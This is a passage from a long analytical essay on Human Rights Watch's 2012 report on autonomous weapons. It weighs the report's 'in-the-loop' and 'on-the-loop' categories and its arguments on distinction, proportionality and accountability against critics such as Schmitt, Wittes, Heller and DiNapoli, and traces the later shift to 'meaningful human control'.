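In this table, "yes" means that the argument applies to a weapon if its premises are correct.

| Argument | Unsupervised weapons | Weapons with too little supervision | Remotely controlled drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | Yes | Partly, because an operator may still adjust general limits | No |
| Military necessity | Yes | Yes, unless the weapon pauses between shots | No |
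| Martens Clause | Yes | Probably, but less strongly | Much less clearly |
| Lack of empathy | Yes | Yes | No, except in the case of repression |
| Easier resort to war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Not as written | No |

To illustrate the problem of distinction, Docherty and her colleagues imagine two children playing with toy guns close to a soldier, their frightened mother chasing them and shouting at them to stop. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, and would hold fire, whereas a robot might detect one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

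If the sentry gun were on its veto setting, an operator with ten seconds and a clear picture could see that these were children and press "stop". If the operator had only half a second, the family would be no safer than with no operator at all. The argument therefore applies to badly supervised weapons for the same reason it applies to unsupervised ones.

Schmitt thought that software could handle some of this. A sensor that recognised a child would greatly lower the estimated probability that the target was a combatant, and one that detected a weapon would raise it. The children with toy guns would trigger both. People would have to decide in advance how much doubt should stop the weapon from firing, and Schmitt expected this to be difficult because a soldier may reasonably accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

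His larger objection was that a weapon unfit for a city may be lawful elsewhere, a point he and Thurnher illustrated with the SCUD missile. A force could use a robot that cannot recognise civilians against a tank formation in remote desert, or from warships far from shipping routes. A weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants. One designed for empty places would need a limit on its range, area or running time to keep it there. On this view, the principle of distinction justifies rules about where armies may use autonomous weapons, supervised or not, but not a ban on the whole class.

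Human Rights Watch could have answered with an example from its own survey of weapons. The Phalanx was built to defend ships, but the United States moved it to the middle of Baghdad. A rule based on where an army plans to use a weapon gives little protection if the army later uses it elsewhere.

Human Rights Watch illustrated proportionality with an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Whether the aircraft may attack depends on how many civilians are nearby and how much the leader's death would matter at that moment. Human Rights Watch argued that no programmer could foresee every such situation, and that the law relies on the common sense and good faith of commanders.

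Schmitt thought it would be easier for machines to estimate civilian harm than to judge military advantage. American forces already had a procedure for estimating harm that accounted for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people were inside, and he saw no reason why a machine could not do something similar. He doubted that machines would judge military advantage well in the near future. He suggested that people set a cautious maximum of civilian harm for each type of target, such as a tank. The weapon could then adjust that maximum within limits, for example by raising it when it found a concentration of tanks.

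Such a limit can quickly go out of date. Schmitt himself noted that destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Somebody has to keep updating the limit, and the overstretched operator of a swarm might manage that. A person who cannot examine fifty separate attacks may still be able to lower the limit for all fifty aircraft after hearing that the enemy is retreating. Weak supervision therefore helps more with proportionality than with distinction, although it would not help much with the leader in the city, because the value of the target and the people around him are specific to that attack.

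Human Rights Watch's example for military necessity was a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. It might not be able to tell whether the person was badly wounded, slightly hurt or pretending, and might shoot again unnecessarily. Schmitt replied that military necessity is a principle underlying all of the law, not a separate rule. If a target offers no military advantage, the other rules already forbid the attack.

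He may be right about the classification, but the example still holds because the law separately protects soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight. The example is less useful as an argument about supervision. A designer could make the gun stop after each hit and wait for a command. Even a slow operator would then have time to look, and the second shot would be in the loop whatever the category of the first.

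To show what public conscience might require under the Martens Clause, Docherty and her colleagues cited a survey by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who supported developing autonomous weapons. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life, and acceptance of a weapon fell as human control over it decreased. Human Rights Watch treated the survey as descriptive because of its sample size.

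The survey gives some support for objecting to weak supervision, since a weapon is under very little human control if its operator has only half a second to veto an attack. But if acceptance falls gradually as control decreases, the survey cannot show where a ban should begin. The later polls that Rosert and Sauer cite don't show this either. In one, 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, and in another, 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. These results don't show whether respondents would think an army had handed over control if a soldier were sitting beside the weapon.

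Schmitt also objected on legal grounds. By its own terms, the clause applies only where no treaty does. Because so many treaties now govern weapons, he thought the clause was very unlikely to prohibit a weapon by itself.

Human Rights Watch accepted that robots would not act out of fear or rage, but argued that a soldier's capacity for compassion is one of the best safeguards civilians have. Schmitt answered that emotions also drive people to atrocities, citing Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. Both points are true, and neither side measured which effect is larger. An operator can show mercy only after noticing someone who deserves it, so the compassion argument applies in full to a weapon whose operator has no time to look.

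Human Rights Watch also feared that dictators would use robots against crowds that human troops might refuse to shoot. This worry also applies to weapons outside the proposed ban, because a ruler who needs a few loyal drone crews has an easier task than one who needs thousands of soldiers to obey. If the robots fire unless an operator vetoes the attack, the ruler does not even need loyal operators, because the robots will keep firing if an operator walks out in protest.

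The claim that leaders will go to war more readily when they risk fewer of their own troops applies as much to Predator drones as to autonomous aircraft. If it justifies a ban, it also justifies banning drones, which the report's categories separate from the weapons it wants banned. Autonomy might make the problem worse, because remotely controlled aircraft still need crews and a working connection, but this is only a difference of degree. Schmitt added that humanitarian law does not require an attacker to accept risk.

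Mark, the commenter on Duck of Minerva, feared that automated systems too complex for people to understand might start a war on their own, a danger more specific to autonomy. An operator with half a second to intervene would be a poor defence against that.

Human Rights Watch argued that nobody could fairly be held accountable for an unlawful attack by a fully autonomous weapon. Schmitt replied that people can still be responsible for an attack they do not control. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is an operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area where civilians and soldiers are mixed. A commander who knew, or should have known, of the crime and did nothing is also liable.

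His answer covers malice and recklessness well but is weaker on the case that worried Human Rights Watch more, in which a weapon that passed its tests does something nobody expected. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that targeting mistakes will always leave an accountability gap.

A badly supervised weapon poses almost the reverse problem. The recommendation says that keeping people in the loop makes it easier to identify someone to hold accountable, and a nominal supervisor is very easy to identify. An army could blame the soldier at the screen for an attack they had no real chance of stopping, and overlook the officers who assigned fifty guns to one person. This would have been a good reason to include such weapons in the ban, but the accountability chapter does not discuss supervisors.

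### Would a ban preserve human error?

Benjamin Wittes of Lawfare objected to the ban even assuming that robots would often do worse than people. Wittes argued that a complete ban makes sense only if human involvement is better in every application. If robots would protect civilians better in even a few applications, the ban would lead to civilian deaths that the technology could have prevented.

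He described an underwater weapon that hunts enemy military submarines, and pointed out that very few civilian submarines could be mistaken for them. His other main example was a robot that targets uniformed soldiers advancing on American positions in a war between states. A factory robot could already sort coloured pills faster than any person and without mistakes, so he thought it conceivable that a machine might one day recognise uniforms more reliably than a soldier.

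Malinowski thought there was "an enormous gulf" between sorting pills and recognising combatants, but his main reply applied whatever the limits of technology. He agreed that machines do not panic or tire, can approach a target more closely because they have no lives to lose, and process information quickly. But he argued that a remotely controlled weapon has all these advantages while a person still decides whether to fire. The submarine hunter could find its target by itself, and a controller could then decide whether to approve the torpedo. He asked why anyone would not want that extra check.

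The logic is strong where a weapon fires only if the machine selects a target and a person approves it. Suppose the machine wrongly marks ten civilians as targets and the operator notices eight of the mistakes. Two civilians die instead of ten. If the operator approves everything, all ten die, as they would have without an operator. But an operator who can also fire against the machine's recommendation, as a drone crew can, may add mistakes of their own. Schmitt cited two American F-15 pilots who made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in 1994, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

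Asking for approval also takes time and needs a connection. Malinowski did not explain how the submarine hunter would contact its controller, and radio signals travel very poorly through seawater.

Wittes responded with two cases in which he thought a human decision would come too late. In the first, people have chosen to target a terrorist leader who stays close to women and children. A small, quiet robot hovers nearby for a long time, calculates how far away the civilians are, and strikes in the split second when its tiny explosive will kill only him. In the second, a Hellfire missile steers itself into the ground if it calculates, after launch, that the risk to civilians has risen above what the people who fired it would accept.

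Both machines could save lives, but neither is clearly a fully autonomous weapon. People selected the leader and ordered the attack, and the robot chooses only when to carry it out. The Pentagon's 2012 directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons to choose the moment of attack, and page 2 of "Losing Humanity" would class the robot as in-the-loop if a command to attack a particular person is enough to meet its definition. The missile also attacks on a human command, and can do nothing independently except call off the attack. The submarine hunter and the robot that recognises uniforms are better tests of the ban because they select their own targets.

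Malinowski's defence also shows that the ban had little need for the on-the-loop category. He wanted a person to approve every attack on people. That would exclude a gun whose operator can only veto a shot, whether the operator has ten seconds or ten minutes to do so. A rule based on whether a weapon needs a command to fire would be easier to state than the rule on pages 46 and 47, but it would prohibit some weapons whose supervisors have enough time to do their job.

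Wittes also saw no need for a treaty, because existing law already forbids the use of weapons that cannot respect distinction and proportionality, and states review new weapons for compliance. The exception would be a treaty meant to keep humans in the loop even where robots obeyed the law better, which some supporters of a ban wanted.

### A ban that does not depend on civilians

Rosert and Sauer share Human Rights Watch's concern for civilians but think it is a poor basis for a ban. Campaigners had successfully argued that landmines and cluster munitions were indiscriminate, and they reused the argument for robots. But robots, unlike landmines, might one day learn to recognise civilians, and the legal argument would then no longer apply. Rosert and Sauer thought this unlikely but not impossible in 2019, and progress in AI since then has made it harder to dismiss. The argument also implies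 that robots may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe, and it could lead governments to restrict where they use the weapons instead of banning them, as Schmitt would prefer.

Rosert and Sauer would rely first on human dignity. A machine that kills a person, soldier or civilian, has no conception of what it means to take a life and treats its victim as a data point. They argue that this wrongs the person who dies and also harms the society that does the killing, which no longer has to bear the moral burden. Critics object that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Rosert and Sauer answer that proportionality and civilian status are vague too, and that the laws of war depend on both.

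Their argument divides weapons differently from the arguments in "Losing Humanity". It does not apply to a gun that shoots down mortar rounds, because the gun's target is not a person. It applies to every weapon that kills people without a human decision, however accurate the weapon is. It also applies to a weapon whose operator approves each shot without thinking, since the victim gets no more consideration than the victim of an unattended gun. Human Rights Watch's definition on page 2 does not cover that last weapon.

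The argument cannot persuade someone who cares only about how many people die. If a robot would kill ten people by mistake and soldiers would kill twenty, ten more people die under the ban, and its supporters have to say that dignity justifies those deaths.

### Heller and his critics

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, observed in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that nearly every critique rests on the idea that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human. The 2012 case fits this description, since Human Rights Watch announced its report by saying that the weapons would "inherently lack human qualities" that restrain the killing of civilians. Heller argued that human bias, fear and anger are what make war cruel, and that fighting with machines will eventually be more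 humane.

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published a symposium on Heller's article. Schwarz and Renic, who both belong to Noel Sharkey's committee, accused him of comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine. One of his figures, a weapon detection rate of nearly 95 percent, came from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They wanted him to look at how armies use such systems in practice, and quoted a report that operators of the American Maven software could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato" of acceptances.

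Those operators were in the loop, so the example is stronger evidence against nominal human approval than against autonomous weapons. Schwarz and Renic also credited Heller with reminding readers that putting humans "on-the-loop" does not solve the moral and legal problems. Heller and his critics therefore agree that a supervisor may add very little, but Heller sees this as a reason to rely on the machine where it performs well, while Schwarz and Renic see it as a reason not to build the machine.

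Heller replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it proves that the weapon would obey the law there at least as well as human soldiers would. He thought that machines might soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. If they never met it anywhere, he would join the campaign against them.

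Heller accepts that some cases need human judgment, and his example is two boys with toy guns, much like the scene in "Losing Humanity". But he thinks such cases are exceptions, because the law mostly depends on things that a camera can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Bo had pointed out that many states still find it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are surrendering or wounded. Heller's answer is convincing for soldiers who surrender but less so for the wounded, since a badly injured soldier may be unable to give any signal.

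Bo also thought it was wrong to compare humans against machines, because most armies are combining the two. So the important questions are how they divide the work and whether software shapes the choices of the people who are supposed to control it. Heller agreed that this deserved study. His own rule was that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can.

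The rule leaves out the weapons that Human Rights Watch had added to its definition on page 2. Putting a person in the loop will not make an unreliable weapon safe if that person has only half a second to respond or cannot check what the weapon has found. Heller notes that automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, but an unreliable machine is often wrong. His own test would bar a state from using such a weapon wherever soldiers would obey the law better, while Human Rights Watch would have barred the state from building it.

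## Can a clear line be drawn between human and machine control?

A treaty that bans some armed robots and allows others has to define the line between them. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors at American University and Columbia University, doubted that anyone could do this. In *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique* (2012), published a week after "Losing Humanity", they predicted that automation would advance gradually, "slowly and indistinctly eroding the role of the human in the firing loop". They expected no "ascertainable break-point" between weapons that people control and those that machines control.

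### A role that shrinks by degrees

In a hypothetical early model of the sentry gun, with only a camera and a motor, the operator searches the picture, finds a person, aims and fires. The next model highlights anything that moves. Later models mark which moving things are people, then which people seem to be armed, then which of those to deal with first. Another upgrade aims the gun, and another recommends a shot. No single change seems to hand control to the machine, but by the end the operator does very little. Anderson and Waxman describe lethal autonomy arriving this way, "one small step at a time", in an essay whose abstract Wittes (2012) reproduced in *Readings* on Lawfare.

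Anderson and Waxman also objected to banning development. Autonomous weapons use largely the same technology as civilian machines and unarmed military ones. Software that finds people in a picture, for example, could be used in a rescue drone or a gun. They thought it would not be feasible to separate the forbidden parts from the rest, or to decide when in a weapon's development the ban should begin.

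They wanted the United States to develop its own standards for increasingly automated weapons, apply them from the design stage onwards, and encourage other countries to do the same. The standards would not have to be legally binding. This approach doesn't require a single line, because officials can adjust their requirements with each upgrade, but it also lets every government decide how much human control is enough.

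Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch replied in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, a post published by Anderson and Waxman (2012) on 5 December. He agreed that autonomy would probably advance in small steps, but was sure that armed forces understood the difference between a person making life-or-death decisions and a machine making them. He doubted that Russian and Chinese generals would be eager to exchange ideas with NATO on programming robots to obey the law. On shared technology, he pointed out that states had banned blinding laser weapons even though lasers have many acceptable uses.

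Armed forces can tell a Predator drone operated by a crew from an unattended gun. But Malinowski gave no test for the models in between, which were the ones that worried Anderson and Waxman. The laser precedent is only a partial answer, because the 1995 protocol prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development or production. It shows that states can ban a weapon made from ordinary components, but not that they can identify such a weapon in a laboratory.

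### One task on a long scale

Benjamin Wittes wrote that autonomy is a spectrum and that "Losing Humanity" was confused about what the word means. In his view, a fully autonomous robot could give itself a mission, whereas Human Rights Watch was objecting to the automation of a single task, deciding whether to use lethal force in a particular situation.

He meant this as a criticism, but it makes a line easier to draw. If the objection concerns one task, a treaty doesn't have to measure the autonomy of the whole machine. A robot could steer, navigate and land by itself and still be acceptable, as long as a person decides when it fires.

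Wittes referred his readers to a paper by William Marra and Sonia McNeil. Anderson (2012) had announced the first version on Lawfare in *Understanding 'The Loop'* in May, six months before Human Rights Watch published its report. Marra and McNeil (2013) argue in the journal version, *Understanding "the Loop"*, that autonomy has three components: how rarely a machine needs its operator, how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings, and how freely it can change its plan to complete a mission.

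Marra and McNeil illustrate these components with a robot called Hal that meets a boulder on a road. One version of Hal stops and asks for help. Another finds its own way around. A third calculates that it has an 80 percent chance of jumping over the boulder, and lowers its usual requirement of 90 percent so that it can try. A robot may score highly on one component and poorly on another, which is one reason Marra and McNeil see no clear line between automated and autonomous machines.

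They also reproduce a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The last column below applies his levels to a gun's decision to fire, using the categories in "Losing Humanity".

| Sheridan's level | What the computer does | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then one | Human-in-the-loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Human-in-the-loop |
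| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Human-on-the-loop |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, and may inform a person afterwards | Human-out-of-the-loop for that shot |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The computer's role grows at every level, but level 6 is the first at which the gun fires if nobody does anything. A scale with many levels can therefore contain a clear break, at least for the decision to fire.

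Marra and McNeil used that break themselves. They called the debate over whether humans are in or out of the loop "too simplistic", since a machine may go through the loop thousands of times in a mission, each time for a different task. But they also suggested that a regulation could prohibit any machine from shooting above level 5, even if it was technically capable of more. Another of their options would allow machines to make decisions to kill as long as a person was responsible for their errors. Still, their paper, which Wittes cited against the report's treatment of autonomy, describes a workable line.

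Other scales have no such break. The Air Force Research Laboratory's scale runs from 0, for a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, for full autonomy. Its intermediate levels concern abilities such as adapting to faults and coordinating several vehicles. Marra and McNeil placed most American drones of the time at levels 0 to 2. A drone could rank much higher on this scale without any change in who decides to fire.

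Anderson and Waxman's objection still has force below level 6. At level 3, a computer that shows an operator three possible targets out of forty has already ruled out the other thirty-seven, even though it still needs the operator's permission to fire. There is a clear point at which that permission is no longer required, but the human judgment behind it can shrink almost to nothing before that point is reached.

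Even the break between levels 5 and 6 can be hard to find in practice. People have studied the USS Vincennes' 1988 attack on an airliner for decades, and published accounts still put it on both sides of that break. In Singer's account, the crew authorised the attack, which would put it at level 5 or below. According to Marra and McNeil, the crew had a veto and "allowed the machine to shoot", which sounds like level 6.

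### Malinowski's "man in the loop"

*Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots* (Wittes, 2013) contains a January 2013 post in which Malinowski proposed a specific line. He wanted to prohibit lethal force "unless there is a 'man in the loop.'" He thought this would be much simpler than regulation, which would require writing precise rules in advance for every situation in which a robot might kill.

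He gave examples of how such rules could fail. A robot programmed to attack people in enemy uniform might meet children wearing jackets they had taken from dead soldiers. An enemy that usually travelled in tanks might seize pickup trucks while civilians were also fleeing in pickups. He argued that people can adapt to such surprises but are much worse at foreseeing them. He also noted that the four participants in the debate were struggling to define a robot's possible functions, even with plenty of time to think.

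Malinowski accepted that fully autonomous robots might sometimes use force lawfully and ethically, in a few cases even against people. He was willing to give up those cases in return for a rule that governments could understand and apply. His argument is more modest than the claim in "Losing Humanity" that such robots could never comply with the law, and better AI weakens it less.

He had already said in December that a person should approve every attack on people. That requirement is stricter than the report's line because it would prohibit every on-the-loop weapon used against people, including the well-supervised ones that page 2 of "Losing Humanity" allows. He did not present this as a change in Human Rights Watch's position.

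Outsiders also disagreed about what the organisation wanted to ban. Two days after the report appeared, *Rage Against the Machines* (2012), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, took the ban to cover all on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. This reading overlooked the qualification about limited supervision, but it was close to the position Malinowski defended less than two months later. Schmitt and Thurnher, writing after CNAS, made the opposite mistake of reading the ban too narrowly.

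Malinowski wrote that the Pentagon had "just adopted such a rule". This was roughly true of its default policy towards human targets, but it was less firm than he implied. In its April 2013 review, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2013) posted online, Human Rights Watch pointed out that the policy would last no more than ten years and that senior officials could waive it.

Malinowski's reply to cases like Wittes's hovering robot complicates the line between human and machine control. He objected to letting a robot choose the time and place of an attack that a person had ordered, because the robot would be weighing the value of human lives. He asked how people would feel if a computer had judged the death of someone they loved to be proportionate.

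If the person's order is enough to satisfy Malinowski's line, the line allows a weapon he found troubling. Otherwise, a person must also judge the risk to civilians, perhaps again shortly before the strike. Marra and McNeil had recommended asking which loop matters and which of its stages need a person. A treaty that only required a "man in the loop" would leave both questions unanswered.

### Two guns and two lines

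Suppose two sentry guns fire at people unless an operator vetoes the shot. The first gun's operator has two minutes to veto, a clear live picture and no other guns to watch, and the gun holds fire if the connection fails. The second gun's operator has half a second.

| | Line in "Losing Humanity" | Malinowski's line |
|---|---|---|
| Gun with a two-minute veto | Allowed | Banned |
| Gun with a half-second veto | Banned | Banned |
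| What an inspector must establish | Whether the operator can understand, decide and act in time | Whether the gun can fire at a person without a command |

Malinowski's line is clearer because a weapon falls on the same side of it whether a person has half a second, fifteen seconds or two minutes to veto an attack. Under the report's line, the half-second and two-minute cases are easy to classify, but the fifteen-second case is not, because Human Rights Watch never set a threshold.

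Malinowski's clear rule has drawbacks. It would ban the first gun even if the operator studied each person carefully and stopped every mistaken attack. An army could also make the second gun comply by rewiring it to require approval and training its operator to press "fire" as soon as an alert appears, with hardly any human judgment. Malinowski's rule therefore covers more weapons with a veto than the report's does, but it does nothing about careless approval.

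He could reply that what the gun does when its operator does nothing matters more than the average quality of supervision. This is a good reason to prefer requiring the operator's approval when the targets are people, but it assumes that the operator would otherwise use the power to refuse.

His line is also easier to verify, at least in a demonstration. An inspector could place a dummy in front of the gun, tell the operator not to touch anything, and see whether the gun fires. To apply the report's line, the inspector would need to know what operators see during real fighting, how many alerts they receive and how many other weapons they are watching. Few armies would share this information, and it could change from day to day.

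Neither test would prevent cheating. An army could install different software after the inspector left, and the difference between approval and a veto might be a few lines of code. Secure records of every command and shot would help investigators after an attack, if the state released them. Investigators could learn from them that someone pressed a button, and how quickly, but not what that person understood. The problem is even harder for a ban on development, because engineers can write most of the software before anyone decides whether the gun will need permission to fire. Anderson and Waxman had the better argument on this point.

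They also doubted that the states that worried them most would comply with a ban. Their example was Syria, which had acquired chemical weapons despite the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Syria did not join the convention until 2013, so the example shows only that a treaty may fail to restrain a determined state that has not joined it. It is not evidence that members will cheat.

### What a monitor adds

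Schmitt and Thurnher saw a human monitor with an override as the only real difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and they gave Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome as examples of supervised ones. Human Rights Watch had described Iron Dome as waiting for an operator's command, but Schmitt and Thurnher noted that it could also operate automatically while allowing an operator to intervene. If both descriptions are correct, Iron Dome can fall on either side of Malinowski's line, although he would exempt it because it shoots at rockets.

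Their view implies a weakness in a treaty that bans fully autonomous weapons but permits supervised ones. An army could obey the treaty in peacetime, then make its supervised weapons fully autonomous by sending the monitors away. Because the army would not need to develop or produce anything new, a ban on production would do little to delay the change, and the treaty would depend mainly on its ban on use.

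Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that "operational realities" would lead the United States to give up keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting. They pointed to the same problems of staffing, communications and speed as the Pentagon's planners, citing an estimate that a single Predator needs at least 55 people to operate it. They offered the prediction as a reason not to forgo the technology, but it also supports Malinowski's worry that weapons already in military arsenals would be very difficult to ban.

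Drawing the line at human approval would only partly solve the problem, because a gun that recommends targets and waits for permission also contains nearly everything it needs to attack alone. A Predator drone in 2012 could follow a programmed route without its crew, but it could not choose a person to shoot. How quickly an army could make a weapon fully autonomous depends much more on whether the weapon can already select targets than on whether its operator has a "fire" button or a "stop" button. A treaty meant to prevent a sudden switch to full autonomy would have to restrict target-selection software, even in weapons that people control. That would bring back the difficulty of separating forbidden from permitted technology.

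The human monitor still matters, since a good one can stop mistaken attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the machines accurately, but their description does little to show how valuable the supervision is.

### The case for dropping the loop

Some recent critics, including Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, want to abandon this vocabulary. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) cites the definitions in "Losing Humanity" and argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using the loop to evaluate AI.

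He first objects that people can choose what counts as the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it means driving the car, because the driver steers and decides when to use the system, but on the loop if it means only controlling the car's speed. He finds the same ambiguity in the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an unmanned aircraft that would take general directions from a pilot in another plane. The pilot might seem to be on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

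The 2012 scheme is less vulnerable to this problem than everyday talk about loops because it specifies which decisions matter, namely selecting targets and delivering force. But it doesn't specify how precisely a person must describe the target, so the wingman would still be hard to classify.

DiNapoli's second complaint is that the loop sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. A person can be in or on it while "awake or asleep at the switch". His example is the C-RAM, whose former operator told him that the human "just presses the button" to authorise the weapon to track and destroy an incoming projectile. This supports the US Army's account, in which the operator gives permission, over Singer's, in which the operator can only veto. But DiNapoli also reports that the C-RAM can work with a person directly involved, overseeing it or absent from the process, so both accounts may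 be right about different modes.

This second complaint is close to Human Rights Watch's argument in 2012, and DiNapoli cites "Losing Humanity" for the view that people whose supervision is very limited are really out of the loop. His criticism applies to the three labels on their own, but much less to the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, which Human Rights Watch had widened because a human presence could be nominal. It still applies to approval without thought, which "Losing Humanity" leaves in the loop (page 2). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) expresses the concern more broadly, asking states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated".

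DiNapoli also argues that the idea of the loop draws attention to operators and away from designers. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The US Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely. The 2012 categories share this weakness because they classify a weapon by what its operator can do and leave out why the operator might fail, such as a confusing screen.

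DiNapoli and Human Rights Watch disagree most about the remedy. He would replace the loop with "meaningful human control", which he thinks people can exercise through design and testing as well as during an attack. On this view, even a C-RAM in fully autonomous mode may be under human control, because its programming reflects its engineers' judgment. This argument is fairly persuasive for mortar rounds, which engineers can describe in advance by their speed and path, but much less so for people, whose status may depend on what they are doing at that moment.

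DiNapoli and Human Rights Watch disagree most sharply about swarms. DiNapoli thinks that one person can control a swarm without following each aircraft, if feedback arrives quickly enough for the person to correct it. He compares this to microwaving popcorn, where nobody controls the individual kernels but a person can stop the oven when they start to burn. Human Rights Watch wanted a person to judge each attack, and stopping a swarm after its first mistake is too late for that.

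## Did Human Rights Watch keep the categories after 2012?

Human Rights Watch used the three categories for a few years and then stopped relying on them. It repeated them in its April 2013 review of the Pentagon's directive and in a footnote in 2015. By then it was starting to define killer robots by how much control people have over an attack. From 2019 it backed a treaty that would cover every weapon that picks its own targets, whether or not anyone supervises it.

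### Categories in a footnote

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) extended the case against killer robots from war to policing, where the law generally sets stricter limits on lethal force. The summary describes fully autonomous weapons as robots that would identify and fire on targets "without meaningful human intervention". The first chapter adds that, unlike remotely controlled drones, they would have no human "in the loop". Neither passage mentions on-the-loop weapons. A gun whose operator has half a second to press "stop" would presumably count as fully autonomous, because nobody can intervene meaningfully in that time, but Human Rights Watch did not discuss this case there.

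Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which examines who would answer for a robot's unlawful attacks, defines fully autonomous weapons in two ways. In the main text, they are weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". A footnote sets out the three categories in almost the same words as in 2012, again without a source, and repeats the rule that an on-the-loop weapon is fully autonomous if its supervision is too limited to matter. Both definitions cover the gun with the half-second veto. They may differ on a gun whose operator approves every shot without looking, which is in the loop according to the footnote even though arguably nobody has meaningful control of it.

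*Mind the Gap* also gave a reason, missing from "Losing Humanity", why a weapon's supervisor might escape responsibility when supervision is poor. Human Rights Watch argued that a commander would often be unable to prevent a robot's unlawful attack, for example because communications had failed or the robot "acted too fast to be stopped". By the same reasoning, an operator with half a second to react would not be held responsible.

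### From a type of machine to a quality of control

The loop categories classify weapons, whereas meaningful human control is a standard for whether the people using them know enough, and can do enough, to decide if an attack should happen.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for diplomats, explains the standard of meaningful human control without using the three categories. Under this standard, people must control the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". *Making the Case* (December 2016) likewise refers to control "over individual attacks". A commander who sends fifty armed aircraft into a valley and can recall them controls the operation, but may not control any of the attacks. The standard needs no special rule for weak supervision, because a supervisor who cannot affect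 an attack does not control it.

The 2016 memorandum cites the landmine treaty as a precedent. The treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that a victim sets off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. It therefore permits a Claymore mine, which sprays fragments in one direction, when a soldier triggers it but not when a tripwire does. A treaty can thus treat the same device in two ways depending on who decides when it explodes. The precedent gives less support to a standard based on the quality of control, since the treaty does not regulate how carefully the soldier looks before detonating the mine.

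Human Rights Watch also suggested that if the law required meaningful human control, a commander could be criminally liable for using any weapon without it, even if no unlawful attack followed. Prosecutors could then pursue, rather than the soldier, the officer who put one soldier in charge of fifty guns.

The memorandum does not explain why Human Rights Watch had set the categories aside. The new standard may have appealed to it partly for diplomatic reasons, since it counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the 2014 talks in Geneva and at least 27 a year later. The change was smaller than it looks, because the 2012 rule about limited supervision already concerned the quality of control. Human Rights Watch had applied that rule only to on-the-loop weapons, and now extended the same idea to weapons in all three categories.

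What counts as "meaningful" became clearer in papers that Bonnie Docherty and her students prepared for the campaign coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) divides control into three sets of components:

- **Decision-making:** the operator understands the surroundings and the weapon, and has enough time to deliberate.
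- **Technological:** the weapon is predictable and reliable, passes on relevant information, and allows a person to intervene after activation.
- **Operational:** there are limits on where the weapon operates, for how long, and against what.

No component is sufficient by itself, so an override is now only one consideration among several. Three months later, Docherty (2020), in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper of questions and answers, called human control "a spectrum" and wrote that merely switching a weapon on would not be enough. She also objected to "intervention" as a standard, because limited oversight might satisfy it. (Human Rights Watch had itself used "meaningful human intervention" in 2014.)

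Neither paper sets a minimum time for deliberation, so the question of how limited is too limited remained open. Docherty answered the complaint that the term is too abstract by arguing that international law already uses similar terms, such as a commander's "effective command and control", and that courts, commentaries and governments clarify them over time. That is a fair defence of a legal standard, but it offers little help to an engineer who has to decide this year how long a countdown should be.

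### From one ban to prohibitions and regulations

Until at least 2016, Human Rights Watch wanted a single ban on fully autonomous weapons. It explained in *Mind the Gap* why it rejected regulation. Supporters of cluster munitions often argued that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in a desert, but even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas. Monitors would also have to judge each use of a regulated weapon separately, and would probably argue about matters such as what counts as a populated area. A ban would be easier to enforce and would attach a stronger stigma to the weapons.

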